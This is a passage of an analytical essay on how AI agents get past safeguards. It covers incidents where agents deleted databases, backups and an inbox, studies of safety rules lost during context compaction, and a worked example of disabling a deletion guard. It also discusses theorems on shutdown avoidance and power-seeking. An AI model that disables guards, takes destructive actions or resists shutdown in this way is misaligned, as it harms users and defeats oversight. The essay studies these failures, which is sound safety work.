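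During the clean-up, Grigorev copied over his old Terraform files so that the agent could compare the two sets of servers. When the agent unpacked them, the old state file replaced the current one. The old file also listed the live database of a course platform he ran. The agent then decided that Terraform's destroy command would be "cleaner and simpler" than removing items another way. The command deleted the database, which held two and a half years of students' work, along with its automatic backups. AWS staff found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see in his account and restored the database 24 hours after the deletion.

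The agent was trying to remove duplicates, and losing the backups did not help with that. As in plan A, the cause was a shared component. One Terraform set-up managed both projects, and the backups depended on the database they were protecting. The agent had advised Grigorev to keep the projects separate, but he wanted to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had not expected the backups to disappear with the database, and he has since created backups that Terraform does not manage.

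The PocketOS deletion is a more mixed case. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account of it in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway was PocketOS's cloud provider. The agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it as a means of deleting the storage volume. Losing the backups was a side effect, though Railway also had copies elsewhere.

Railway's dashboard would have delayed the deletion by 48 hours, but the agent used the programming interface, which had no such delay. Nothing in Abdelwahab's account suggests that the agent chose the interface to avoid the delay. If it didn't, this is another case of an agent bypassing a safeguard incidentally.

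Few such cases are publicly documented, and both of these accounts come from people with a stake in the incident. Neither involves a lost audit log, perhaps because such losses go unnoticed.

### Rules lost when an agent shortens its memory

Some safeguards exist only as instructions in an agent's context window, the limited amount of text a language model can take in at once. When a long task fills the window, the software that runs the agent typically asks a model for a summary, discards the earlier text and continues from the summary. This process, called compaction, resembles plan A because it clears space so that the task can continue, and may remove a rule stored in the same place.

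Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had told an agent to ask for confirmation before acting on her email. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the agent deleted her inbox anyway, after working well for weeks on a test inbox. Yue blamed compaction, writing that "it lost my original instruction", according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The cause is not certain, because she had also tried to remove every instruction telling the agent to be proactive and thought she might have missed one.

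Her experience prompted Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) to run an experiment, reported in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told to. Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction. When the researchers repeated the instruction after compaction, the agent deleted emails without approval in only 13 sessions, so the missing instruction explained much of the problem but not all of it.

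In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) isolated the effect of losing a rule during compaction, when a summary replaces the earlier conversation. One model broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it, and in none when Chen put it back into the same summary. Across seven models, compaction raised the rate of violations from 0% to 30%. Compaction mainly threatens rules that exist only in the conversation. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for an organisation's own policies, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for actions that models often refuse anyway, and they did not rise for requests to disable audit logging.

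In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents a programming task with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one rule and the tenth left out about two, even though the model was told to keep constraints. In real coding sessions, summaries left out 6% of the instructions about which features to build but 37% of those about what not to do or touch. Salle and colleagues suggest that the model keeps what it needs to continue the task, which doesn't include the restrictions.

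If that explanation is right, the loss is incidental. But agents in their experiment began cheating before the first compaction, so missing rules can't explain why the cheating started. Salle and colleagues point out that an agent already breaking a rule may have little incentive to repeat it in a summary. The omission could then result from the cheating.

### Harmless steps that add up to evasion

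An agent might also evade a safeguard through steps that each have an innocent purpose. In *Deep Deceptiveness*, Nate Soares (2023) imagines an AI that has learned in training to drop any thought of deceiving its operators. It sends instructions to a laboratory, where people review unusually long messages before acting on them. The AI can't think about the review, but it can notice that some messages cause delays. It looks for patterns, restates the problem in abstract terms and finds a way to send its instructions without the delay, which evades the reviewers even though the AI never thought about deceiving them.

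Soares argues that this kind of deception would be hard to train away because the AI is useful precisely because it looks for patterns and restates problems. He says developers would have to either build an AI that gains nothing from deception or understand its thinking well enough to notice when useful habits combine dangerously.

The circumvention is targeted, even though no single thought was aimed at the review and the AI knew it only as a delay. We can test this by removing one of the plan's effects and checking whether the plan still works. If the new way of sending instructions did not avoid the review, the delay would return and the plan would fail, so avoiding the review was a means to the AI's goal.

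The story is a thought experiment, and Soares calls it "fanciful". Mark Xu, of the Alignment Research Center, asked why the AI would take such an elaborate detour instead of doing something "far more mundane". Soares agreed the question was fair.

Suppose a job on the example server needs 20 commands, and the agent loses 0.01 points for each command it issues. The agent writes them into a script, runs it and then deletes it to keep the disk tidy. It loses 0.03 points for these three steps instead of 0.20. If the log records only the script's name, logging continues but no longer shows what the agent did. The circumvention is incidental, because the agent would have saved just as many points if the log had recorded the script's contents.

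Training would favour the script even on a server with no log. But training can also favour a habit because it defeats a safeguard. *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* describes an example from 2000, when the computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying the evolution of simulated organisms. To limit how fast they replicated, he measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms eventually evolved to pause replication during the test and resume it afterwards. The pause spread because it defeated his test, though none of the organisms was trying to fool him.

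Something similar could happen with compaction. Salle and colleagues note that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, includes summarising in its model's reinforcement learning. If summaries that omit a restriction lead to higher rewards, training could favour them without the model reasoning about the restriction. For an operator, this would be closer to targeted circumvention than to an accident, because further training could adapt the habit to a new safeguard.

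None of the three compaction studies tested whether training rewards a model for omitting rules from its summaries. A developer could test this by comparing how often the summaries drop rules that reduce the model's reward with how often they drop similar rules that don't. If training is rewarding the omissions, the gap should grow as training continues.

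## How a safeguard becomes something the plan must remove

Plan B contains a command that only switches off the deletion guard, so something must have led the agent to look for a way to do that. Ordinary planning is enough to prompt this search, even if the agent has no objection to restrictions as such.

### From goal to subgoal

Many classical planners work backwards from the goal. On the example server, the goal is disk use below 90%, and deleting the 120 gigabytes of disk images would achieve it. The deletion has three preconditions: the images must exist, the agent must have permission to delete files, and the guard must be off. Only the last is unmet, so the planner adds "guard off" to its subgoals, searches for an action with that effect, and finds the command that switches off the guard. It completes plan B by placing this command before the deletion.

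The planner treats "guard off" like any other missing precondition. If the images had been on a disconnected disk, it would have added the subgoal "disk connected" and a command to connect the disk. An agent built on a language model usually doesn't keep an explicit list of subgoals, but it can arrive at the same plan by trying the deletion, reading the error message and working out how to make the error go away.

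An agent that didn't know about the guard would learn of it from that error message, but an agent can finish its work without discovering the audit log.

### When the guard is worth defeating

The guard becomes a target only if four conditions hold. First, it must block a plan the agent would otherwise prefer. Second, the agent's model of the server must include the guard, or at least the fact that something is stopping the deletion. Third, the agent must be able to defeat the guard. Fourth, the plan that defeats it must be worth more to the agent, after subtracting its downsides, than the best way of reaching the goal that leaves every safeguard working.

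An essay on a much larger danger, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, sorts the prerequisites for an AI takeover in a similar way, into the AI's capacity for planning, the content of its goals and its incentives. For the guard, we can write the incentive as an inequality:

qG − c − h > P

Here G is the value of reaching the goal, and q is the chance that the attempt to defeat the guard succeeds. c is the total loss from running the plan's commands, whether or not the attempt succeeds. h is any further loss the agent expects from defeating the guard, such as a penalty if an operator notices. P is the value of the best permitted route, or 0 if there is none, since the agent can always do nothing.

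Under the earlier scoring, with no chance of failure and no expected penalty, the left side is 0.97 for plan B. An agent that overlooked the scratch folder has no permitted route, so it goes ahead with plan B. An agent that knows about the folder could delete it and spare the log's subfolder. That is also worth 0.97, so plan B would no longer have an advantage. But plan A is worth 0.98, so this agent would choose it, leaving the guard alone and breaking the log.

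Suppose instead that there is no scratch folder, and the only permitted route is to move old files to another machine, which takes ten commands and is worth 0.90. The table compares this case with one that has no permitted route.

| | Permitted route worth 0.90 | No permitted route |
|---|---|---|
| Plan B's advantage | 0.07 | 0.97 |
| Chance of success needed to make plan B worthwhile | More than 93% | More than 3% |
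| Expected loss (h) that would remove the advantage | 0.07 | 0.97 |
| Plan B's advantage if the goal is worth 10 points | 0.07 | 9.97 |

If operators notice half of all attempts, and the agent counts each discovery as a loss of 0.2 points, h is 0.1. That is enough to protect the guard when the ten-command route is open, but far too little when it is closed. Any value the agent places on the guard itself has the same effect as a penalty. Raising the stakes, as in the last row, makes no difference when both plans reach the goal, because both gain equally, but it matters a great deal when defeating the guard is the only way to succeed.

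Real agents rarely calculate this inequality, and may act from habit or misjudge every term. It still predicts which changes should affect what they do. Consistent with this, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that agents took more forbidden shortcuts when the official route was blocked.

### The robot that fetches coffee

The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates the problem with a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee: "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) uses this line to support a general argument about human control. The robot places no value on staying on, but it can't deliver the coffee if somebody switches it off on the way, so "off switch disabled" can become a subgoal in the same way as "guard off".

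The deletion guard blocks the deletion every time, but an off switch has no effect until somebody presses it. The robot's reason to disable the switch therefore depends on how likely somebody is to press it. Clark discounts the value of the goal by d = vL to account for possible human intervention, where v is the probability that people intervene and L is the average loss when they do. If an attempt to prevent intervention works with probability q but uses up c in value, it is not worthwhile when d is below c/q.

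Suppose the coffee is worth 1 point, and trying to disable the switch loses the robot 0.02 points and works nine times in ten. The threshold is about 0.022. If people stop the robot on one trip in ten, the discount is 0.1 and the robot has an incentive to disable the switch. At one trip in a hundred, the discount is 0.01 and the robot should leave the switch alone. Tampering could alarm people and make them more likely to intervene, which would raise the threshold.

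The robot has options besides disabling the switch. Clark considers four responses: the agent can comply, make itself indispensable, influence the people in charge, or remove their ability to intervene. Which one it prefers depends on the drawbacks of each. A robot that persuades its owner never to press the switch leaves the hardware intact, but the switch no longer works as a safeguard. This is also targeted circumvention, and inspecting the switch would not reveal it.

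The argument also has an exception when an agent expects people to catch its mistakes, even if it has no doubts about its goal. Suppose the person at the switch would needlessly ruin one trip in a hundred, but would also correct wrong turns that would otherwise ruin five. With the switch disabled, the robot would deliver four fewer coffees per hundred trips, so it has reason to leave the switch working. Clark also excludes goals that do not require the agent to keep running. A robot that can order coffee with a single message still achieves its goal if somebody switches it off afterwards.

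### Why many goals lead to the same subgoals

In 2008, Stephen Omohundro argued that goal-driven systems would tend to protect themselves, preserve their goals and acquire resources. Clark quotes him describing these as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". One of Omohundro's examples was a chess-playing robot that resists attempts to turn it off. The robot would have the same reason to avoid shutdown if its job were sorting post.

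The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the idea more generally in 2012, in what is now known as the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that some subgoals would improve an agent's chances of success for "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These subgoals include preserving itself, keeping its goals unchanged, improving its thinking, developing better technology and acquiring more resources.

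If the thesis is right, some safeguards are much more exposed than others. An early shutdown helps hardly any long task, so an off switch can be binding for almost any goal. The same is true of a cap on an agent's budget or computing power. The deletion guard is binding only for an agent whose task requires deleting the files it protects.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) disputes Bostrom's inference that many agents will pursue a subgoal if it would help with many goals. Money would help Thorstad achieve many things, but Thorstad would not rob a bank, even with no risk of being caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. These concerns make h large in the inequality. Bostrom's argument shows that defeating a safeguard often has benefits, but to predict whether an agent will do it, one also needs to know what else the agent cares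 about.

### Closing one way round the guard

Suppose the administrator responds to plan B by removing the command that switches off the guard. Deleting the disk images would still free enough space, so the agent may look for another way past the guard. It could delete the file that restarts the guard and then stop the guard's process. This plan takes four commands and is worth 0.96. If the administrator prevents that as well, the agent could copy the guard's settings, remove the images from the list of protected files and load the new version. That plan takes five commands and is worth 0.95.

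Eliezer Yudkowsky called this problem the "nearest unblocked strategy". In the main example from the article of that name on Arbital, a wiki about AI alignment, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps with the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin, so the programmers subtract 100 points for that. It switches to cocaine, then to researching a drug that is not on the list. When they ban all forcible drugging by the AI, it plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay humans, and then to run an advertising campaign for heroin. Each time, the AI changes its plan only as much as it must to avoid the latest penalty.

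As *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* points out, the banned behaviour probably scored highly by the AI's own standard. A close variant is likely to keep most of that score, so the replacement tends to resemble the banned plan. On the server, each patch lowers the agent's score by only about a hundredth of a point. If the ten-command permitted route is available, the administrator has to keep closing gaps until every remaining way round the guard takes at least ten commands. If there is no permitted route, any way round the guard that takes fewer than 100 commands is still worth using.

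Arbital gives three preconditions for the problem. First, the AI must search for plans by their results, or by some other standard that a similar plan could also meet. Second, the situation must be too complicated for anyone to list all the similar plans. In noughts and crosses, by contrast, a programmer who forbids the centre square can check that no other square serves the same purpose. Third, the AI must lack an exact definition of what people value. A chess program does not need endless patches, because the rules define exactly what counts as winning.

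In the comments on the article, one critic largely accepted the reasoning but doubted that anyone would build an AI that maximises a goal subject to a list of penalties, because that "looks totally doomed". The reply was that advanced agents of other designs would probably end up maximising something. The critic has a point about how developers specify goals, and today's agents are not simple maximisers with penalties attached. But operators add safeguards one at a time, often after an incident, and an agent that searches for ways to finish a task could respond to each new safeguard as the article describes.

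### For how many goals is it better to stay on?

Instrumental convergence is a claim about a "wide range" of goals, which several theorems try to make precise. Suppose a robot can let people switch it off, which leads to a single outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. We know nothing about its goal, so we give each of the four outcomes an independent random reward from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the probability that the robot must stay on to reach the best one is 3/4. If staying on gave it a choice of 99 outcomes instead of three, the probability would be 99/100.

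In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a more general result that does not require independent rewards. They start with any assignment of rewards to outcomes and consider every way of rearranging the rewards. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be arranged in 24 ways, and the highest reward lies behind "on" in 18 of them and behind "off" in 6. They call an option better for "most" reward functions if, for any starting rewards, at least as many arrangements favour it as favour the alternative.

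They call a state powerful if an agent there can achieve a wide range of goals, and measure this by the average value of the best result available. In the small case, suppose each reward is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. An agent that is off gets 0.5 on average, because it has to take whatever reward "off" has. An agent that is on can get 0.75 on average, because it can choose the highest of three random rewards.

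The shutdown result applies to agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time, so only the final outcome matters. An agent that cares only about its next step would compare "off" with the single state it enters by staying on, and with random rewards it would choose each half the time. Turner and colleagues give the video game Pac-Man as a larger example. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends in one final state, whereas a surviving player can reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding immediate death, even though most of them don't resemble the game's normal scoring.

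### Agents that do not optimise perfectly

Real agents seldom find the best plan. Turner and Tadepalli extended the argument to many of them in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They call a decision rule retargetable if changing an adjustable setting, such as its goal, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. In one of their examples, the setting is a number from 1 to 6, and the rule chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. This rule optimises nothing, but five of its six settings lead to B. The result does not apply to a rule that always chooses A, because that rule is not retargetable.

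The small case gives a similar answer for a careless agent. Suppose the robot picks at random between its two favourite outcomes. "Off" is one of them half the time, and the robot then picks it half the time, so it ends up on in three cases out of four. The result is robust, but it has little to do with intelligence or determination, because it comes mostly from there being more outcomes in which the robot is on than off.

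Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), also covers agents whose plans are within a small amount, ε, of the best. If ε is 0.1 in the small case, an agent that stays on still gets at least 0.65 on average, compared with 0.5 for one that is off.

An agent must also know how to reach its options. Turner and colleagues describe a state that can lead to two valuable outcomes, but only through two specific actions among an astronomical number. An agent learning by trial and error would almost certainly never find those actions, so in practice the state gives it less power than one with fewer options that are easier to find. If the robot knew how to reach only one of the three outcomes available when it stays on, a random goal would be no more likely to favour staying on than shutting down.

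### What critics of the theorems object to

One of Thorstad's objections in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) is that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems. Designers do not choose rewards at random, and what matters is how agents will behave given the choices designers actually make. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) similarly argue that what matters is whether a subgoal serves the goals future systems will actually have, which may not be typical of goals in general. Turner and colleagues had already acknowledged that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but added that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

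Thorstad develops this into an objection about rearranging rewards. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would become a robber if the two values were swapped, but we can infer almost nothing from this about how that person will behave or how easily they could have become a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the options makes most rearrangements criminal without making the person more dangerous. Similarly, 18 arrangements out of 24 would be alarming only if training were about equally likely to produce each of them.

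Another objection is that the argument depends on how outcomes are counted. Thorstad imagines replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it might count sheep. If "off" led to ten outcomes and "on" led to three, a random goal would favour shutdown ten times in thirteen. A sensible agent might treat the ten outcomes as one, since counting different sheep makes no real difference. But then we cannot predict how agents will behave from the number of states, as the original argument for expecting them to avoid shutdown did.

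Thorstad argues more broadly against the claim that AI agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Even a proof that most agents avoid shutdown would be far from enough to establish that claim. This objection matters less for ordinary safeguards, since an agent can switch off a deletion guard without seeking to control the world.

### Tarsney's defence

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends a limited version of the thesis without relying on counts of states. One position gives an agent more power than another if it offers all the same options and at least one more, where an option is a probability distribution over final outcomes. Tarsney proves that an agent with a random goal is more likely than not to choose the position with more power. If the larger set of options extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost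 certain to choose that position.

Survival usually qualifies, because an agent that stays on can still do nothing. This offers a reply to the Dreamland objection. If an agent can still shut down later, staying on for now preserves its access to every state that shutdown could lead to, however many there are. In the small case, staying on would be better for three-quarters of goals and equally good for the rest, so a robot that broke ties at random would stay on seven times in eight. The reply fails if the robot can only shut down now, because each choice then rules out something the other allows.

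The deletion guard fits this account too. Switching it off lets the agent delete the images and leaves all its other options intact. If this took no time or resources, it would be at least as good as leaving the guard on for every goal, and better for goals that require deleting the images. Breaking the audit log would add no such option, because the log doesn't block any actions.

Defeating a safeguard is rarely free, however. In the original small case, with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, suppose the robot must pay to prevent a shutdown. The share of goals for which this is worthwhile falls quickly as the price rises:

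| Cost of preventing shutdown | Share of goals for which it is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 65% |
| 0.3 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 27% |

Tarsney also proves that no ranking by power can predict every choice made by agents with random goals, because some agents are easier to please than others. Suppose there are four outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the others equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to a half, with the other three sharing the rest. An agent that is easy to please, and dislikes only one outcome, prefers the first position because it can rule that outcome out. An agent that is hard to please, and likes only one outcome, prefers the second because it can make that outcome more likely, so neither position gives more power to every agent.

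Real choices usually involve such trade-offs, so the thesis may predict little about an agent working among many others of similar strength. It would predict more about an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, which is attractive for almost any goal. An agent might also dislike power-seeking itself. Tarsney answers that, if we know nothing about the agent's preferences, this dislike is no more likely than an attraction to power. That is a fair reply when the agent is unknown, but it is weak for trained agents, whose developers may have worked hard to create the dislike. Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems will have random goals, and allows that they may predictably avoid seeking power.

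The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argued that if an agent's desires are random, we should think it no more likely than not to choose to promote its own survival. Clark replies that the coffee argument doesn't rely on random goals. It needs only one goal, as long as the agent must keep running to achieve it and does not expect people to correct its mistakes. But Clark concedes that we can't predict what an agent will do if we know the direction of an incentive but not its size.

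### Counting goals is not counting plans

These results count goals, not plans, so they do not measure how common targeted circumvention is. In the small case, three-quarters of goals favour staying on, but an agent may have many plans for reaching the outcome it prefers. Suppose there are 1,000 plans for each outcome behind "on", and ten of them, or 1%, include a step that disables the off switch. If 900 of them included that step, the figure would be 90%, but three-quarters of goals would still favour staying on.

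Turner and colleagues also caution that their main theorem shows where agents tend to end up, but not which actions take them there. One robot might walk to a coffee machine in the next room and unintentionally move out of range of its remote off switch, circumventing it incidentally. Another might target the switch by cutting its wire before setting off. A third might leave the switch working and finish the job because nobody tried to stop it. All three are still switched on at the end, so the theorem does not distinguish between them.

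## Counting the plans that circumvent a safeguard

The claim that most plans would defeat a safeguard is an estimate of a fraction. That fraction depends on what counts as circumvention, which plans are in the denominator and how much weight each plan gets. People often leave at least one of these choices unstated. With the example server unchanged, different choices can move the share of plans that target the deletion guard from under 1% to 100%.

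### Shares of a plan space

Speck, Hecher and colleagues (2025), in *Counting and Reasoning with Plans*, give one precise version of the fraction. They take every plan that reaches the goal in at most ℓ steps and calculate how many of them contain a given action:

share = (goal-reaching plans of at most ℓ steps that contain the action) ÷ (all goal-reaching plans of at most ℓ steps)

In their example, a researcher has to wake up and give a talk at a conference. Two plans achieve this within four steps. One is to wake up, go to the conference and give the talk, and the other adds getting ready before leaving. "Get ready" therefore appears in 50% of the plans, "wake up" in 100%, and "sleep" in none.

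Planning researchers call an action that appears in every plan a landmark. If the example server had no permitted route, "switch off the guard" would be a landmark for the clean-up job, and its share would be 100% under any weighting of the plans. An action that appears in no plan always has a share of 0%. Any share in between depends on the weights, and Speck and colleagues give every plan equal weight.

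These shares are hard to compute. Finding out whether any plan of limited length contains a given action is NP-complete, about as hard as finding a plan. Counting the plans is harder, and computer scientists think that checking whether a share equals a given value is harder still. Speck and colleagues nevertheless built Planalyst, a tool that translates a planning task into a logical formula and can reason about trillions of plans. Like other planning methods, it needs a complete list of each action's effects, so the count below uses a made-up server simple enough to work out by hand.

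### A server with a hundred commands

Suppose a program writes plans for the server by drawing each step at random from 100 commands. Two commands stop the audit log as a side effect, one switches off the deletion guard, and one deletes the protected files. The deletion works only if the guard is already off. Nothing switches the guard or the log back on. Because the program doesn't choose steps for a reason, "targeted" here means only that a plan contains the two essential steps of plan B in working order, with "guard off" somewhere before "delete protected files".

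Each step has a 98% chance of leaving the log alone. For plans of n steps, the share that stops the log is therefore:

1 − 0.98ⁿ

This comes to 18% for ten steps and 64% for fifty.

The targeted share takes a little more work. A sequence lacks the pair if it never switches off the guard, which has probability 0.99ⁿ. It also lacks the pair if it switches off the guard for the first time at some step and never deletes the protected files after that. For any particular step, this has probability 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹, because each of the other n − 1 steps has to avoid one command. There are n steps at which it could happen, so the share that does contain the pair is:

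1 − 0.99ⁿ − n(0.01)(0.99ⁿ⁻¹)

This is 0.4% for ten steps and 8.9% for fifty.

| What counts as circumvention | Ten-step plans | Fifty-step plans |
|---|---|---|
| The log stops | 18% | 64% |
| The guard goes off, whatever follows | 10% | 39% |
| The guard goes off and the plan later deletes the protected files | 0.4% | 8.9% |
| Either safeguard goes down | 26% | 78% |

In ten-step plans, failure of the log is 43 times as common as the guard and deletion steps occurring in the required order. In fifty-step plans, it is only seven times as common, because the number of ways to place two steps in order grows roughly with the square of the plan's length.

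In most plans that switch off the guard, no deletion follows, so switching it off achieves nothing. These plans also count as incidental, because nothing else in them depends on the guard being off. An analyst who counted every plan containing the command "guard off" as targeted would overstate the targeted share more than twentyfold.

The count also depends on the number of safeguards. If the server had ten logs like this one, each with its own two commands that could stop it, 89% of ten-step plans would stop at least one log.

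### Counting only the plans that work

Nearly all of these random plans are useless. Suppose we keep only the ten-step plans that free enough disk space. A plan can do this by switching off the guard and later deleting the protected files, or by a permitted route, which is a particular set of harmless commands in a particular order. Other commands may come in between. The result depends heavily on how many steps the permitted route takes:

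| Steps in the permitted route | Ten-step plans that reach the goal | Of these, plans that contain the targeted pair | Of these, plans that stop the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 4% | 17% |
| 2 | 0.85% | 50% | 15% |
| 3 | 0.44% | 97% | 15% |
| No permitted route | 0.43% | 100% | 15% |

A random plan is much less likely to contain a long route than a short one. About 9.6% of ten-step plans contain a given command, 0.43% contain two given commands in order, and 0.011% contain three. The targeted pair always takes two steps, so plans containing it are a small share of successful plans when the permitted route is shorter, and most of them when the permitted route is longer. In the earlier version of the example where the only permitted route took ten commands, exactly one of the 100¹⁰ ten-step plans would contain that route.

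Stopping the log has little to do with reaching the goal. A plan that reaches the goal through the guard uses two of its ten steps to do so, and each of the other eight still has a 2% chance of stopping the log. The share of these plans that stop the log is therefore 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15%. This is slightly lower than the original 18% only because there are fewer free steps.

An agent that searches for a plan by trial and error applies the same filter. If the permitted route takes three steps, an agent trying random ten-step plans would need about 230 attempts on average to find one that works, and that plan would almost certainly go through the guard. If it accepted only the permitted route, it would need about 8,800 attempts. Searching for success favours getting past the guard because the guard is in the way, but even a harder search does not favour stopping the log, which brings the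 agent no closer to success.

The exception is a useful command that also breaks the log, as in plan A. Suppose that one of the two log-stopping commands deletes the scratch folder, and that this frees enough space on its own. If the only other way to succeed is through the guard, 96% of successful ten-step plans now stop the log. The circumvention is still incidental, because the command appears in so many successful plans for the space it frees. To predict incidental damage, an analyst therefore needs to know whether any of the commands that do the job also break the safeguard.

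The 2% figure also depends on the agent using every command equally often. An agent cleaning a disk runs many deletion commands. If one in ten of its steps stopped the log, the log would fail in 65% of ten-step plans, even if none of those steps was necessary.

### Weighting by length, or counting only the cheapest plan

So far every plan has counted equally, which favours long plans. With 100 commands to choose from, there are 100 times as many eleven-step plans as ten-step plans. About 99% of all plans up to a given maximum length have exactly that length, so the result depends largely on the maximum chosen.

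Giving shorter plans more weight avoids this. Suppose each extra step divides a plan's weight by 200. There are 100 times as many plans at each new length, so the total weight halves with each step and the weighted average length is two steps. Another option is to count only the working plan that takes the least effort, as an ideal effort-minimizing planner would. The next table compares these rules for plans that reach the goal. The log figures assume a three-step permitted route.

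| Which plans count | Targeted, if the permitted route takes one step | Targeted, if it takes three steps | Log stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten-step plans, equally | 4% | 97% | 15% |
| All fifty-step plans, equally | 20% | 88% | 62% |
| Plans of any length, with short ones favoured | 1% | 99% | 6% |
| The cheapest plan only | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Favouring short plans pushes the targeted share towards 0% or 100%, and counting only the shortest plan makes it exactly 0% or 100%. Adding two harmless steps to the permitted route then makes the planner switch routes. If both routes take two steps, the planner's choice depends on how it breaks ties.

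Incidental damage mostly comes from unnecessary steps, so it becomes rarer as plans get shorter. Useful steps can still cause it, though. When the permitted route takes three steps, the shortest plan is "guard off" and "delete protected files", neither of which touches the log. When the shortest plan is a single deletion that breaks the log, as in plan A, the incidental share is 100%.

A route's length depends on how one describes the actions. Suppose somebody replaces one of the 96 other commands with a script that switches off the guard and deletes the protected files. The targeted route now takes one step instead of two. If the permitted route takes two steps, the targeted route's share of successful ten-step plans rises from 50% to 96%, even though the agent can't do anything new.

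### Bensinger's randomly sampled plan

In a 2023 essay for MIRI, Rob Bensinger imagines drawing a random plan, weighted by length, from those that achieve a "superhumanly ambitious" technological goal. His example is inventing fast whole-brain emulation, which means running a working copy of a human brain on a computer at high speed. He argues that carrying out such a plan would almost certainly wipe out humanity. He accepts that some successful plans would be safe, but thinks the vast majority would not be.

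He gives three reasons. The goal is so hard that achieving it usually requires knowledge and technology with many other dangerous uses. A plan is also more likely to succeed if it gathers resources and removes potential threats. Finally, human bodies and the food, water and air people need are resources that a plan could use for something else, and people are potential threats because they could build a rival AI.

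Bensinger counts plans that kill everyone, not plans that defeat a safeguard, but any safeguard that needs people to operate it would fail in all of them. His reasons cover both kinds of circumvention. A plan that kills people because they might interfere is targeted, like a plan that switches off the guard. A plan that uses up the air or farmland for some other purpose kills the operators as a side effect, so it circumvents their off switch incidentally. Having dangerous technology doesn't circumvent anything by itself, but it makes both kinds easier.

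His follow-up, *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023), leans towards targeted circumvention. Bensinger argues that most goals that place no value on human welfare would favour killing everyone if there were an easy and reliable way to do it. A commenter replied that the default is indifference to human survival, and that wanting to kill people requires a stronger assumption. An AI that still depends on human industry would first have to be confident that it could replace that industry, because removing people is not a useful step if the rest of the plan needs them.

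Indifference does not guarantee safety, however. *But why would the AI kill us?* sets out to explain why an AI truly indifferent to humanity would still destroy all sentient life that originated on Earth. This claim is about side effects, so showing that the AI has no reason to attack anyone would not refute it.

### Real planners do not sample at random

The most common objection is that nobody builds an AI that picks plans at random. One commenter on MIRI's essay called the idea "exceedingly inefficient" and pointed out that developers train language models to imitate human writing. Bensinger had partly anticipated this in a footnote, where he concedes that random plans are not a good model of machine learning systems. He argues that people trust everyday plans because the plans are weak or because other humans made them, and that neither reason will apply to advanced AI.

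Quintin Pope, another critic in the discussion, argued that one can describe any method of producing plans as random sampling with some set of weights, so calling it random is uninformative until one knows the weights. A defender asked why it wasn't enough for an AI's weights to differ from a human's, since arbitrary weights are unlikely to produce the plans a person would choose. Pope answered that people's learning biases also differ without making everybody's values incompatible, and that training on human data gives networks some human-like biases.

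A small change to the server example supports Pope's point about weights. Suppose an agent has learned from human administrators, and 30% of its attempts follow a permitted route while 1% follow plan B. If both always work, about 3% of its successful attempts are targeted, however many steps the permitted route takes. If somebody closes the permitted route, every successful attempt is targeted, even though the agent's habits are the same. The denominator is restricted in a similar way when an experiment's reported rate covers only runs where the permitted route is closed.

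In *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, Alex Turner (2026) turns this into a general objection. By "AI psychology" he means anything that affects how an AI computes its next action, including its goals and its method of search. He distinguishes two claims that people often confuse. Instrumental convergence, as in the theorems that average over goals, is the claim that most goals favour similar actions. Success-conditioned convergence, as he calls it, is the claim that most plans that achieve a hard goal are dangerous. Bensinger makes the second claim, and Turner replies that "most plans" has no meaning without a rule for weighting them. Weighting by length is one such rule, and it is an assumption about how an AI chooses.

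Turner accepts that the world limits what a planner can do. He imagines standing in a hallway with apples behind a one-way door at one end and bananas behind a one-way door at the other. He has only a few minutes there, so no plan lets him eat both, however he thinks about it, but the hallway doesn't determine which door he picks.

He describes a planner that simply maximises its chance of success:

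chosen plan = the plan p with the highest SuccessProbability(p)

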